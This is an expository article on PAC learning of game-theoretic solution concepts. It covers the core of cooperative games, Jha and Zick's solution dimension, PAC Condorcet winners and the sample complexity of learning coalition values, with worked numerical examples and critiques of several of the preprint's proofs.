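# PAC Learning of Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts from Samples

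## Games, solution concepts and PAC learning

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A solution concept is a rule that defines which outcomes count as solutions. Examples include the ways of splitting a joint profit that give no group a reason to leave, and the prices at which every buyer is content with their purchase. Most solution concepts assume complete information about what each player wants or what each group could achieve. Since the mid-2000s, a group of computer scientists has studied how far these concepts can still be applied when only a random sample of that information is available. They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) model from machine learning theory, which requires that a rule learned from a sample be right, with high probability, on most new cases from the same source.

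Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, illustrate the difficulty with a department head who wants to divide bonuses so that every group of employees receives at least what it could have earned by itself. To check a proposed division, she needs to know the value of every possible group. Twenty employees can form more than a million groups, and each new hire doubles the number. Her records cover only the teams that have worked together, perhaps a few dozen. Balcan and her co-authors consider this lack of data a bigger obstacle to using such solutions than computing time. The computation is also hard. According to *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025), finding even one such division is NP-hard for most cooperative games, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

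### Cooperative games and the core

The bonus problem is a cooperative game with transferable utility, or TU game. It has a set of players N = {1, …, n} and a characteristic function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition, or subset of players, S. The empty coalition has value 0. "Transferable" means that the members of a coalition may divide its value among themselves however they like. A payoff division is a list of payments x₁, …, xₙ, one per player, and x(S) is the total paid to the members of S.

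The best-known solution concept for these games is the core, which dates from work by Donald Gillies in the 1950s. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) restates the standard definition, under which a payoff division is in the core if the payments add up to v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. If x(S) < v(S) for some coalition S, its members could leave, earn v(S) by themselves and all be better off.

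Suppose three employees can earn 90 together (in thousands of dollars), and the smaller groups have the values below.

| Coalition | Value | Paid under 30, 30, 30 | Paid under 40, 30, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one player | 10 | 30 | 40, 30 or 20 |
| {1, 2} | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| {1, 3} | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| {2, 3} | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The equal split is not in the core, because players 1 and 2 receive 60 together and could make 70 without player 3. The division 40, 30, 20 is in the core. Some games have no core division. If every pair were worth 70, adding the three pair conditions would give 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 210, so a stable division would need a total of at least 105, but only 90 is available.

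If the row for {1, 2} were missing, a manager with records of the other rows would find nothing wrong with the equal split, because {1, 2} is the only coalition that objects to it.

Like the core, many other solution concepts require that no case in some set violates the proposed outcome. In a market equilibrium, no buyer can afford a bundle they prefer to their own. In an election, no majority prefers another candidate to the Condorcet winner. These definitions share a form because stability means that no one has a profitable objection, so the definition must cover every possible objection. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) builds a general theory on this observation. One can relax the requirement that no case violates the outcome to a requirement that few do, and then use a sample as evidence of how few.

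### The PAC model

A PAC learning problem has an unknown target function f, such as the characteristic function of a game. The learner knows that f belongs to some hypothesis class C, a set of candidate functions. There is also a probability distribution D over cases (here, coalitions), which the learner does not know. The learner receives m samples, each consisting of a case drawn independently from D and the value of f on it, and must output a hypothesis f* from C. The requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

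Pr[f*(S) ≠ f(S)] ≤ ε for a new case S from D.

The accuracy parameter ε is the largest share of new cases on which the output may be wrong ("approximately correct"). The confidence parameter δ is the largest allowed probability that an unlucky sample leads to an output that exceeds this error ("probably"). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that neither can be zero, because there is always some chance that the sample consists of one case repeated m times, and even a representative sample of finite size will miss some fine detail of D. The sample complexity is the smallest m that achieves the guarantee for given ε and δ, whatever D and f are.

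A PAC guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the samples. If a firm staffs projects only with pairs, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover teams of ten.

For example, suppose that a team of employees wins a contract exactly when it includes every member of some hidden set of key people. With 20 employees there are 2^20 possible key sets, counting the empty one, so the class contains 2^20 hypotheses. A learner can guess that the key set is everyone who was on every winning team in the sample, or the whole staff if the sample has no wins. This guess contains all the true key people, and possibly others who were also on every winning team. It is a consistent hypothesis because it agrees with every record in the sample. The remaining question is how many records the learner needs before a consistent hypothesis is likely to predict new outcomes accurately.

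### The bound for a finite class

The answer takes only a few lines, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give it in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). Call a hypothesis bad if it errs on more than an ε share of cases under D. A given bad hypothesis agrees with one random record with probability less than 1 − ε. The records are independent, so it agrees with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The class contains at most |C| bad hypotheses, and the chance that any of them survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, |C|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

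m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ).

With that many samples, any consistent hypothesis meets the PAC guarantee. The number of samples does not depend on D, so learning does not require knowing D.

For the key-people class with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(2^20/0.05) is about 16.86, and dividing by 0.1 and rounding up gives 169 samples. So 169 records, out of more than a million possible teams, are enough for 95% confidence that the guess is right on at least 90% of new teams. Raising the confidence to 99.9% (δ = 0.001) takes only 208 samples, while raising the accuracy to 99% (ε = 0.01) instead takes 1,686. Doubling the staff to 40 squares the number of hypotheses but raises the original requirement only to 308, because it depends on the logarithm of the class's size.

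Learning from a small sample depends on restricting f to a class C. If C contained every yes-or-no function on the teams that can be formed from 20 people, it would have 2^(2^20) members, and the formula would give a sample size of about 7.3 million, several times the number of teams. A better algorithm would not solve this problem. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, covers every learning algorithm whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible cases. For each such algorithm, there are a target and a distribution on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of erring on an eighth or more of new cases. The proof concentrates D on a set of cases twice the size of the sample, so the learner sees at most half of them. With no restriction on f, the labels of the cases it sees carry no information about the rest.

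The learner must also find a hypothesis consistent with the samples, which is intractable for some classes even though their sample complexity is low. Balcan and colleagues encounter this problem repeatedly, so they call a class "efficiently learnable" only if both the number of samples and the running time are polynomial.

### Infinite classes: VC dimension and pseudo-dimension

Counting hypotheses does not work when the class is infinite, as it is whenever a hypothesis has a real-valued parameter such as a weight or a price. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

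The class of intervals on the number line has VC dimension 2, even though it contains infinitely many intervals. Each interval labels a point "yes" if the point lies inside it. Intervals can shatter two points because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. No set of three points can be shattered, since any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

For a class of VC dimension d, any consistent learner succeeds with a number of samples proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. If d is infinite, no number of samples suffices for every distribution. The known lower bounds lacked the factor ln(1/ε) on d, and the gap stayed open until Hanneke (2016) proved an upper bound that matches them up to constants, in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*.

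General bounds of this kind can be loose in particular cases. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives 1,124 samples for learning an interval. A direct argument about whether the sample comes close enough to the interval's two ends shows that 74 are enough. But a bound based on VC dimension can also be much smaller than one based on counting hypotheses. Under a weighted voting rule for n players, a coalition wins if its members' total weight reaches a quota. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) such rules, so the finite-class bound grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so the VC bound grows only linearly with n.

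Most games assign numbers to coalitions, and the corresponding measure for these games is the pseudo-dimension. Each point has a threshold r, and a function labels the point "yes" if its value there is at least r. The class shatters a set of points if, for some fixed choice of thresholds, its functions produce every possible labelling. The pseudo-dimension is again the size of the largest shattered set.

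For example, in an additive game each player i has a weight wᵢ, and v(S) is the sum of the members' weights. With two players, the coalitions {1} and {2} can be shattered by setting both thresholds at 10 and giving each player a weight of 20 or 0, as the labelling requires. The three coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} cannot be shattered with any thresholds r₁, r₂ and r₃. The labelling yes, yes, no requires w₁ ≥ r₁, w₂ ≥ r₂ and w₁ + w₂ < r₃, so r₁ + r₂ < r₃. The labelling no, no, yes requires r₃ < r₁ + r₂. These inequalities contradict each other, so the pseudo-dimension is 2. When the pseudo-dimension of a class is polynomial in the number of players, its sample complexity is polynomial too.

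### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

So far we have assumed the realizable case, in which the target belongs to the class C and so at least one hypothesis makes no errors. This assumption fails if the records are noisy or the true game isn't of the assumed type. The agnostic case drops the assumption and requires only that the learner's error be at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in C.

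The natural method is to choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. This works if the class has uniform convergence, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed error rates of all its hypotheses are simultaneously close to their true rates. The guarantee must cover all hypotheses at once because the learner chooses after seeing the data, and would otherwise tend to pick a hypothesis whose observed error rate was low by chance. If every observed rate is within ε/2 of the true rate, the chosen hypothesis has a true rate at most ε/2 above its observed rate, and the best hypothesis has an observed rate at most ε/2 above its true rate. The chosen hypothesis's true error rate is therefore at most ε higher than the best one's.

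This requires larger samples. For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of the observed rate being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David sum this bound over a finite class and require accuracy ε/2, which gives a sufficient sample size of (2/ε²) ln(2|C|/δ). In the key-people example, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 3,511 samples, compared with 169 in the realizable case.

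The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε in the realizable case and as 1/ε² in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis, and a hypothesis that errs on one case in ten will usually make a mistake within a few dozen records. In the agnostic case, every hypothesis may make mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish, for example, an error rate of 30% from one of 40%. Observed error rates fluctuate by roughly 1/√m over m samples, so getting the fluctuation below ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Blumer and colleagues point out that the larger sample also makes the observed error rate a reliable estimate of the true one, whether or not any hypothesis in the class fits.

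### From learning theory to games

Valiant introduced the model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) to give a precise account of how a machine could acquire a concept without explicit programming. His version differs slightly from the modern one. A single parameter h controlled both error and confidence, and for the classes he studied, the learned rule could produce only false negatives, as the key-people learner does. Valiant also required polynomial running time as part of the definition. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had worked out the statistical side around 1970, and Blumer and colleagues connected the two by showing that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. David Haussler formalized the agnostic version in 1992.

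Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) brought cooperative games into PAC learning with *Learning to identify winning coalitions in the PAC model*. They calculated VC dimensions for simple games, in which every coalition either wins or loses. In general, simple games need exponentially many samples. The dimension falls dramatically if the game has only one minimum winning coalition (the key-people class again), but other plausible restrictions hardly reduce it. Balcan and colleagues returned to the question in 2015 with a wider range of games, and also showed that a payoff division likely to satisfy most coalitions can be learned from a modest sample even when the game itself cannot. Jha and Zick then generalized this to other solution concepts, using a "solution dimension" in place of the VC dimension.

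Research on auctions arrived at similar mathematics largely separately. Sellers had long used past bids to set reserve prices, while theorists assumed that the distribution of bidders' valuations was known. In *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, first presented in 2014, Cole and Roughgarden (2015) asked how many past valuations a seller needs to earn at least 1 − ε times the best possible expected revenue. They credit computational learning theory as the inspiration, and *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (2015) soon applied the pseudo-dimension directly. A PAC guarantee allows errors on rare cases, so it holds for any distribution D. Expected revenue, however, can come mostly from one rare, very high valuation. No finite sample is therefore enough for every distribution, and Cole and Roughgarden had to restrict the distributions they considered.

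## Defining a solution that holds on most sampled cases

In ordinary PAC learning, the learner sees values of an unknown function and outputs another function of the same kind. A manager who wants a stable division of bonuses sees the values of some teams but must output a list of payments. Payments and team values are different kinds of object, so the usual test of error, whether the output function and the unknown function differ on a given case, doesn't apply. Jha and Zick instead test whether a given case violates a proposed solution. They presented this framework at the EC conference in 2020 and published a journal version in *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation* in 2023. The definitions and proofs below come from the 2019 preprint.

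### The five parts of the problem

A learning problem in this framework consists of:

- an instance space X, the set of possible cases, such as all coalitions;
- a label space Y, the set of things the learner might observe about a case;
- a class of games G, a set of functions from X to Y that contains the unknown game g;
- a solution space S, the set of possible outputs;
- a local loss λ(x, g, s), which equals 1 if case x violates solution s in game g, and 0 otherwise.

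Many familiar problems fit this description.

| Problem | Case x | Solution s | λ(x, g, s) = 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of a TU game | a coalition | a payoff division | the coalition's value exceeds its total payment |
| Stable groups (hedonic game) | a coalition | a partition of the players into groups | every member prefers the coalition to their assigned group |
| Market equilibrium | a bundle of goods | an allocation and prices | some buyer can afford the bundle and prefers it to their own |
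| Condorcet winner | a rival candidate | a candidate | a majority of voters prefers the rival |
| Largest value of a function | a point | a point | the case has a higher value than the solution |
| Ordinary classification | an example | a hypothesis | the hypothesis gives the example the wrong label |

An exact solution satisfies λ(x, g, s) = 0 for every x in X. The PAC version replaces "every" with a probability under the sampling distribution D:

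Pr[λ(x, g, s) = 1] ≤ ε for a case x drawn from D.

The probability on the left is the solution's loss. In the three-employee example, the equal split of 30 each failed only for the coalition {1, 2}. If D is uniform over the seven non-empty coalitions, the equal split has a loss of 1/7, or about 0.14, so it is a PAC solution for ε = 0.15 but not for ε = 0.1. If half of all projects instead go to employees 1 and 2 as a pair, the equal split has a loss of 1/2.

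The local loss covers only requirements that one can check case by case. The condition that the payments add up to v(N) can't be checked this way, so it has to be built into the solution space. Without it the problem would be trivial because, as Jha and Zick point out, one could "cheat" by paying every player an arbitrarily high amount.

A PAC solver is an algorithm that takes m labelled cases and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a solution with a loss of at most ε, for any distribution D and any true game in G. A consistent solver only has to output a solution that none of the sampled cases violates, for any sample from any game in G. The ordinary PAC model is the special case in which G and S are the same class and a violation is a wrong label.

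### The largest sampled value

The simplest problem in the table is to find a point where an unknown function f has a high value. The direct method is to output the sampled point with the highest value. An indirect method would learn an approximation of f and then maximize the approximation. However, learning the approximation may take an exponential number of samples, and an approximation that is wrong on only 1% of points may have its maximum at one of those points.

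To find how many samples this takes, consider the points in the top ε share of D by value. If even one of them is in the sample, then at most an ε share of new points will exceed the sampled maximum. Each draw misses the top share with probability at most 1 − ε, so all m draws miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The method therefore succeeds if

(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

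For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 89.8, so 90 samples are enough. That number doesn't depend on how many variables f has, and the argument requires no assumptions about f.

The guarantee covers the output's rank, not its size. Suppose one point in a thousand has a value of a million and the rest have values below 10. With 90 samples, the method returns a value below 10 about 91% of the time, and this still counts as a success because few new points will be higher. The framework does not cover approximating the true maximum, which is a different and often harder problem.

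### The solution dimension

A poor solution, like a poor hypothesis, may fit the sample by chance. To bound this risk, Jha and Zick define the solution dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension, as the size of the largest shattered set of cases. A set C of cases is shattered if there is a single game g in G such that, for every way of marking the cases in C as "violated" or "not violated", some solution in S produces those marks in g.

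The game stays fixed while the solutions vary. This is why the dimension can be small even when the class of games is enormous.

The largest-value problem has dimension 1, although G contains every function. Shattering two points x₁ and x₂ would require one solution whose value under f is at least f(x₁) but less than f(x₂), and another whose value is at least f(x₂) but less than f(x₁). The first requires f(x₁) < f(x₂) and the second requires f(x₂) < f(x₁), which cannot both hold for the same f.

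For the core, the dimension equals the number of players, n, if the total payment is not fixed. For a given v, a coalition S accepts a division exactly when the sum x(S) is at least v(S). The same test, with v(S) as the threshold, defines the pseudo-dimension of additive games, which is n. Fixing the total payment can only remove solutions, so the dimension is then at most n. A general TU game, by contrast, has 2^n − 1 separate values. The preprint also gives a bound of n for hedonic games and a bound proportional to the number of goods for market equilibria.

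For yes-or-no classifiers, the solution dimension reduces to the VC dimension. Given a target g, flipping g's labels wherever a hypothesis h is wrong recovers h's labels. A class therefore produces every pattern of errors on C exactly when it produces every labelling of C.

This argument fails with three or more labels, because there is more than one possible wrong label. The solution dimension then equals the graph dimension, an older measure from multiclass learning. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set on which the hypotheses in a class can agree and disagree with one fixed labelling in every possible pattern.

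### From dimension to sample size

The main theorem gives two bounds for a problem of solution dimension d, in which α₁ and α₂ are universal constants.

- With m ≥ α₁(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every solution's observed loss is within ε of its true loss.
- With m > (α₂/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) samples, a solution that is consistent with the sample has a true loss of at most ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

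The proof treats solutions as classifiers. With the true game g fixed, each solution s defines a classifier that labels a case "no" if the case violates s and "yes" otherwise. By the definition of the solution dimension, this class of classifiers has VC dimension at most d. The target classifier labels every case "yes", so the classifier for s is wrong exactly on the cases that violate s, and its error rate is the loss of s. The standard VC bounds then give both parts of the theorem. The learner does not need to know g for this argument, but g must be fixed before the sample is drawn.

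General bounds are again loose for simple problems. For d = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the explicit formula of Blumer and colleagues gives 1,284 samples, while the direct argument for the largest value gives 90.

The preprint states that the first bound holds simultaneously for every game in G that agrees with the sample, which is broader than its proof allows. The largest-value problem is a counterexample. Suppose D is continuous, so a new draw has probability zero of landing on a sampled point. For any sample, there is a function that agrees with it and is higher than the sampled maximum at every other point. For that function, the sampled maximum has an observed loss of 0 and a true loss of 1. The guarantee for the true game still holds because the true game, unlike this function, doesn't depend on the sample.

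Consistency is also necessary, in the sense that anyone with a PAC solver can build a randomized consistent solver. Jha and Zick prove this by resampling. Given m cases, they run the PAC solver with ε = 1/(2m) on draws from the uniform distribution over those cases. A solution that violates any of the cases has a loss of at least 1/m, which is more than ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ the output violates none of them.

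### Games that agree on the whole sample

In the realizable case of ordinary learning, a learner with unlimited time can always find a consistent hypothesis by trying every one, because checking a hypothesis against a sampled case requires only the observed label. For many solution concepts, the check also depends on parts of the game that the sample does not include. For example, whether a coalition would break away from a partition depends on how much its members like their assigned groups, and the learner may have no data on those groups.

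An election with five candidates shows how serious this can be. Three voters' rankings of candidates a, b and c form a Condorcet paradox, an example that Jha and Zick also use.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Elections A and B each have three voters and five candidates, a, b, c, d and e. In both elections, two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. All three voters rank d first and e last in election A, and e first and d last in election B. If D is uniform over a, b and c, the samples contain no information about how any voter ranks d or e.

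Both elections produce the same data. Only d beats each of a, b and c in a majority vote in election A, and only e does in election B. A learner that outputs d has a loss of 0 in election A and 1 in election B, and the reverse holds for e. A learner that outputs a, b or c has a loss of 1/3 in both. So no algorithm can guarantee a loss below 1/3 in both elections with high probability, no matter how many samples it has. This is true even though each election has an exact solution and the solution dimension is only 2.

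Learning therefore requires more than a low solution dimension. The dimension bounds how many samples are needed before a consistent solution is reliable, but the learner must also be able to identify such a solution. Jha and Zick call this second condition the consistent solvability criterion. For every sample, there must be a single solution that holds on all the sampled cases in every game in G that agrees with the sample. If the criterion is met and the solution dimension is finite, a PAC solver exists, although it may be slow.

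The largest-value problem meets the criterion because the learner can always choose a sampled point, whose value is known. The core is also fairly easy to handle, because whether a coalition S objects to a division depends on the game only through v(S), which the learner observes as the label of S. If v(N) is also known and every game in the class has a non-empty core, some division satisfies all the sampled coalitions, and the learner can check this from the data. In voting, hedonic games and markets, however, the output may be something the learner has never observed.

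### Condorcet winners from a sample of candidates

Finding a Condorcet winner is difficult when there are thousands of candidates, such as proposals on an online platform, because no voter can rank them all. In the PAC version, candidates are sampled from a distribution D, and the learner sees how every voter ranks the sampled candidates. A candidate c* is a PAC Condorcet winner if, for a new candidate c drawn from D, the probability that a majority of voters prefers c to c* is at most ε. We assume an odd number of voters with strict preferences, so there are no ties.

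The problem is easy when majority preferences are transitive, meaning that if a majority prefers a to b and a majority prefers b to c, then a majority prefers a to c. Majority votes then rank all the candidates in a single order, so finding a winner is the same as finding the largest value. The learner outputs the candidate who beats all the others in the sample. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 sampled candidates are again enough, regardless of the total number of candidates.

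Two well-known kinds of electorate have transitive majorities. In the first, preferences are single-peaked, which means the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right in politics, so that each voter has a favourite position and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. In the second, preferences are single-crossing, which means the voters can be ordered so that, for each pair of candidates, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other.

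Without transitivity, some three candidates form a cycle like the one above. If D is uniform over a, b and c and there are no other candidates, each candidate loses to exactly one of the three and so has a loss of 1/3. No PAC solver exists for any ε below 1/3, because no candidate has a loss that low. Larger cycles of this kind give higher losses. If 101 candidates stand in a circle and each beats the next 50, every candidate has a loss of 50/101 under the uniform distribution. The best candidate's loss never exceeds 1/2, however. In two independent draws from D, the second candidate beats the first with probability at most 1/2, by symmetry, so at least one candidate has a loss of at most 1/2.

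Jha and Zick state that three conditions are equivalent for a class of electorates:

- some consistent solver always returns a candidate from the sample;
- the solution dimension is 1;
- majority preferences are transitive in every electorate in the class.

The solver is equivalent to transitivity because if majorities are transitive, every sample has an unbeaten member, and if they are not, a sample consisting of a three-candidate cycle has none. Transitivity also implies dimension 1, but the converse is false. A cycle of a, b and c with no other candidates has dimension 1, because shattering two cases takes four different solutions and only three exist. Adding a fourth candidate whom everyone ranks last would supply the missing pattern and raise the dimension to 2.

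The preprint also states a bound of log₂(k + 2) on the dimension for electorates with cycles, where k is the size of the largest group of candidates in which every pair belongs to some three-candidate cycle. The third candidate in the cycle may come from outside the group. The proof takes a shattered set of d candidates and, for each pattern of violations, one candidate who produces it. The next step is to exclude the two candidates who produce the all-violated and none-violated patterns and argue that any two of the rest share a cycle.

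That step requires each pattern to include a violation that the other lacks, which is false when one pattern contains the other. An election with 20 candidates breaks the stated bound. It has four original candidates and 16 added ones, one for each subset of the four. Among the original four, each added candidate loses to exactly the members of its own subset. The 16 are ordered by subset size, smallest first, and each beats all who come later. The original four are then shattered, so the dimension is at least 4. But two added candidates never share a cycle if one's subset contains the other's, and a four-member set has at most six subsets of which none contains another. So k is at most 6 + 4 = 10, and log₂(12) is only about 3.6.

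The argument does work for patterns with the same number of violations. There are C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) patterns with exactly ⌊d/2⌋ violated cases, so this number is at most k. The dimension therefore still grows at most logarithmically with k, which was the main point of the result.

### When no solution fits

Some games have no consistent solution. In the earlier example, every pair of employees was worth 70 and only 90 was available. A division of 50, 20 and 20 satisfies two of the three pairs, and no division satisfies all three. If D is uniform over the pairs, the lowest possible loss is therefore 1/3.

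In ordinary agnostic learning, the goal is a loss within ε of the best available. This goal is harder to apply to solutions, because several games may agree with the sample and each may have a different best solution. Jha and Zick offer two definitions.

A worst-case agnostic solver judges each solution by its highest loss in any game that agrees with the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its output must have a loss in the true game that is at most ε above the lowest such worst-case loss. In symbols, writing G|T for the games in G that agree with the sample T, the target is

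min over s of max over g′ in G|T of L(g′, s), plus ε,

where L(g′, s) is the loss of s in game g′.

A Bayesian agnostic solver starts from a prior distribution over games. It must output a solution whose expected loss over the games that agree with the sample is within ε of the minimum.

The two definitions can lead to different outputs. In the five-candidate example, the worst-case loss is 1 for d and e but only 1/3 for a, b and c, so a worst-case solver can choose a. Suppose instead that the solver assigns election A a prior probability of 0.9. Candidate d then has an expected loss of 0.1, which is below 1/3, so the Bayesian choice is d. If election B is the true one, d loses to every candidate in the sample. The Bayesian choice switches from d to a, b or c when the prior probability of election A falls below 2/3.

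Jha and Zick state that the number of samples needed under either definition is proportional to the solution dimension, and that this many samples suffice if one chooses the solution with the lowest worst-case or expected loss on the sample. Their proof relies on the broad version of the main theorem, which covers all the games that agree with the sample at once, so the proof does not hold in general. For the worst-case definition, it can be repaired when G is finite by applying the theorem to each game separately and adding up the failure probabilities, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(|G|/δ). For an infinite class of games, the claim needs some further assumption.

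### Combining several conditions

A local loss often has several components. In a market, for example, a bundle counts as an objection only if the buyer can afford it and prefers it. The combined loss in such cases is 1 only when every component is 1. Under Jha and Zick's rule for these losses, the number of samples depends only on the largest solution dimension among the components, however many there are.

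This is wrong when the number of components grows. Take q cases and let a solution consist of q on-off switches. Component i equals 0 only on case i when switch i is off. Each component has dimension 1, since its value can change on only one case. The combined loss on case i is 1 exactly when switch i is on, so the 2^q settings produce every pattern of losses on the q cases, and the combined dimension is q. The proof in the preprint holds one component's solution fixed while varying the other, but a learner chooses every component's solution after seeing the sample.

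A correct rule must include the number of components. Blumer and colleagues proved that combining q classes of VC dimension at most d in this way gives a dimension of at most 2dq log₂(3q). For two or three components, this differs from the preprint's rule by a constant factor. But the preprint also applies its rule across all the buyers in a market and obtains a bound that depends only on the number of goods. This bound does not follow, because it lacks a term for the number of buyers.

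The learner needs far fewer samples if each component only has to meet its own limit of ε. Applying the main theorem to each component with δ/q in place of δ is then enough, and this adds a log q term to the sample size.

### Upper bounds without lower bounds

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2025) describe the VC dimension as a full characterization of learnability for yes-or-no classification, but the solution dimension does not play that role for solutions learned from samples. The preprint proves only upper bounds on the number of samples needed, and a problem with a high solution dimension can still require few. For example, the bonus problem with no budget limit has dimension n, but a manager who knows that no team is worth more than 100 can pay everyone 100 without seeing any samples.

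Jha and Zick suggest looking for lower bounds on the number of samples using the Natarajan dimension, which gives such bounds in multiclass learning. It resembles the graph dimension but is more demanding, because it fixes two different labels for each point and requires the hypotheses to produce every combination of those labels across the points.

The solution dimension does not limit computing time either. For market equilibria, the preprint proves that every sample has a consistent outcome if one relaxes some of the usual conditions, such as the rule that each good goes to only one buyer. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it does not show how to find the outcome, and Jha and Zick see little reason to expect a fast method for general valuations.

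## Learning the values of coalitions and bundles

Jha and Zick's solvers look for an outcome without first working out what every coalition is worth. The indirect approach is to estimate the whole game from the sample and then apply a solution concept to the estimate. Its first step is to predict the value of a new coalition from the values of those in the sample. This step can fail because the sample is too small to narrow down the class of possible games, or because no fast algorithm can find a game that fits the sample.

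### Simple games: too few samples

Simple games, in which every coalition either wins or loses, have the first problem even when they are monotone, meaning that adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Any labeling of the coalitions with exactly half of the players as "wins" or "loses" matches some monotone game, such as the one in which every larger coalition wins and every smaller one loses. The labels cannot violate monotonicity because no half-size coalition contains another.

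The class therefore shatters the whole family of half-size coalitions. With 20 players, this family has 184,756 members, which is the VC dimension. A shattered set cannot include both a coalition and a larger one that contains it, because monotonicity rules out the smaller winning while the larger loses. By Emanuel Sperner's 1928 theorem, no family without such pairs has more members than the half-size family.

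The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any shattered set, so no learner with at most 92,378 samples can reliably predict the values of new half-size coalitions in every monotone game. *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2020) also restates a general lower bound, that learning a class of VC dimension d requires a number of samples at least proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. For 40 players, d is about 138 billion.

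A learner can easily compute a rule that fits any sample from a monotone game by predicting that a coalition wins exactly when it contains a winning coalition from the sample. But this rule predicts badly because it labels every unseen half-size coalition as losing, so the difficulty is not computational.

The restrictions that Procaccia and Rosenschein studied reduce the VC dimension by very different amounts. With 20 players, the key-people class has dimension 20. If the key set is a single player, the dimension is 4, because there are only 20 hypotheses and shattering five coalitions would take 32. If the only restriction is that two disjoint coalitions can never both win, the dimension is at least 92,378, because the 92,378 half-size coalitions that include player 1 can still take any combination of labels.

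### Games that a few numbers describe

Balcan and colleagues studied classes of games in which a small set of numbers determines the value of every coalition. In an induced subgraph game, each pair of players i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, and a coalition's value is the total weight of the pairs inside it. Each sampled coalition therefore gives one linear equation in the weights. If {1, 2} is worth 5, {1, 3} is worth 4 and {1, 2, 3} is worth 12, then w₂₃ must be 3, which is also the value of {2, 3}. A game with twenty players has 190 weights, and a computer can solve a system of that size quickly.

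The sample determines the value of a new coalition whenever the coalition's equation is a linear combination of the sampled ones, even if it doesn't determine all the weights. Among m + 1 independent draws, at most 190 can fail to be combinations of the rest, and the newest draw is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The chance that the first m draws don't determine the newest coalition's value is therefore at most 190/(m + 1). With 1,899 samples, the error rate is at most 10% on average.

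In a threshold task game, each of the n players has a weight, such as available hours, and each of k tasks has a required weight and a payoff. A coalition earns the payoff of the most valuable task that its total weight allows. When the payoffs are known, the pseudo-dimension is below (k + 1)(n + 2). To see why, suppose we have (k + 1)(n + 2) coalitions, each with its own threshold r. The k payoffs cut the number line into k + 1 intervals, so at least n + 2 of the thresholds lie in the same interval. Each of those coalitions is worth at least its r exactly when it has enough weight for the task whose payoff is at the top of that interval. This is a weighted voting rule, and such rules cannot shatter n + 2 coalitions. With 20 players and five tasks, the pseudo-dimension is below 132.

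A linear program then finds weights and requirements that fit the sample. If the tasks are in order of payoff, a coalition that earned the payoff of task 3 must weigh at least as much as task 3 requires and less than task 4 requires. Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, but multiplying all the weights and requirements by the same number changes nothing, so "less" can become "less by at least 1". (The program in the paper instead uses a small tolerance, which it adds where it should subtract, so setting every weight and requirement to zero would satisfy it.)

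If the payoffs are unknown, the learner uses the ones in the sample. It errs on coalitions with any other payoff, but these are probably rare. If a set of payoffs together accounts for more than an ε share of coalitions, a sample of size m misses all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With k tasks there are at most 2^k such sets, so the payoffs missing from the sample account for more than an ε share of coalitions with probability at most 2^k(1 − ε)^m. For five tasks, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 65 samples are enough to keep the missing share to at most 10% with probability at least 95%.

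### Games that are hard to fit

In a network flow game, each player owns one edge of a directed network, and each edge has a capacity. A coalition's value is the largest flow it can send from a source s to a destination t over its own edges. A network with n edges touches at most 2n nodes, so if each capacity has b binary digits, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is polynomial in n and b, and a polynomial number of samples is enough to learn the game. But Balcan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm learns these games unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt.

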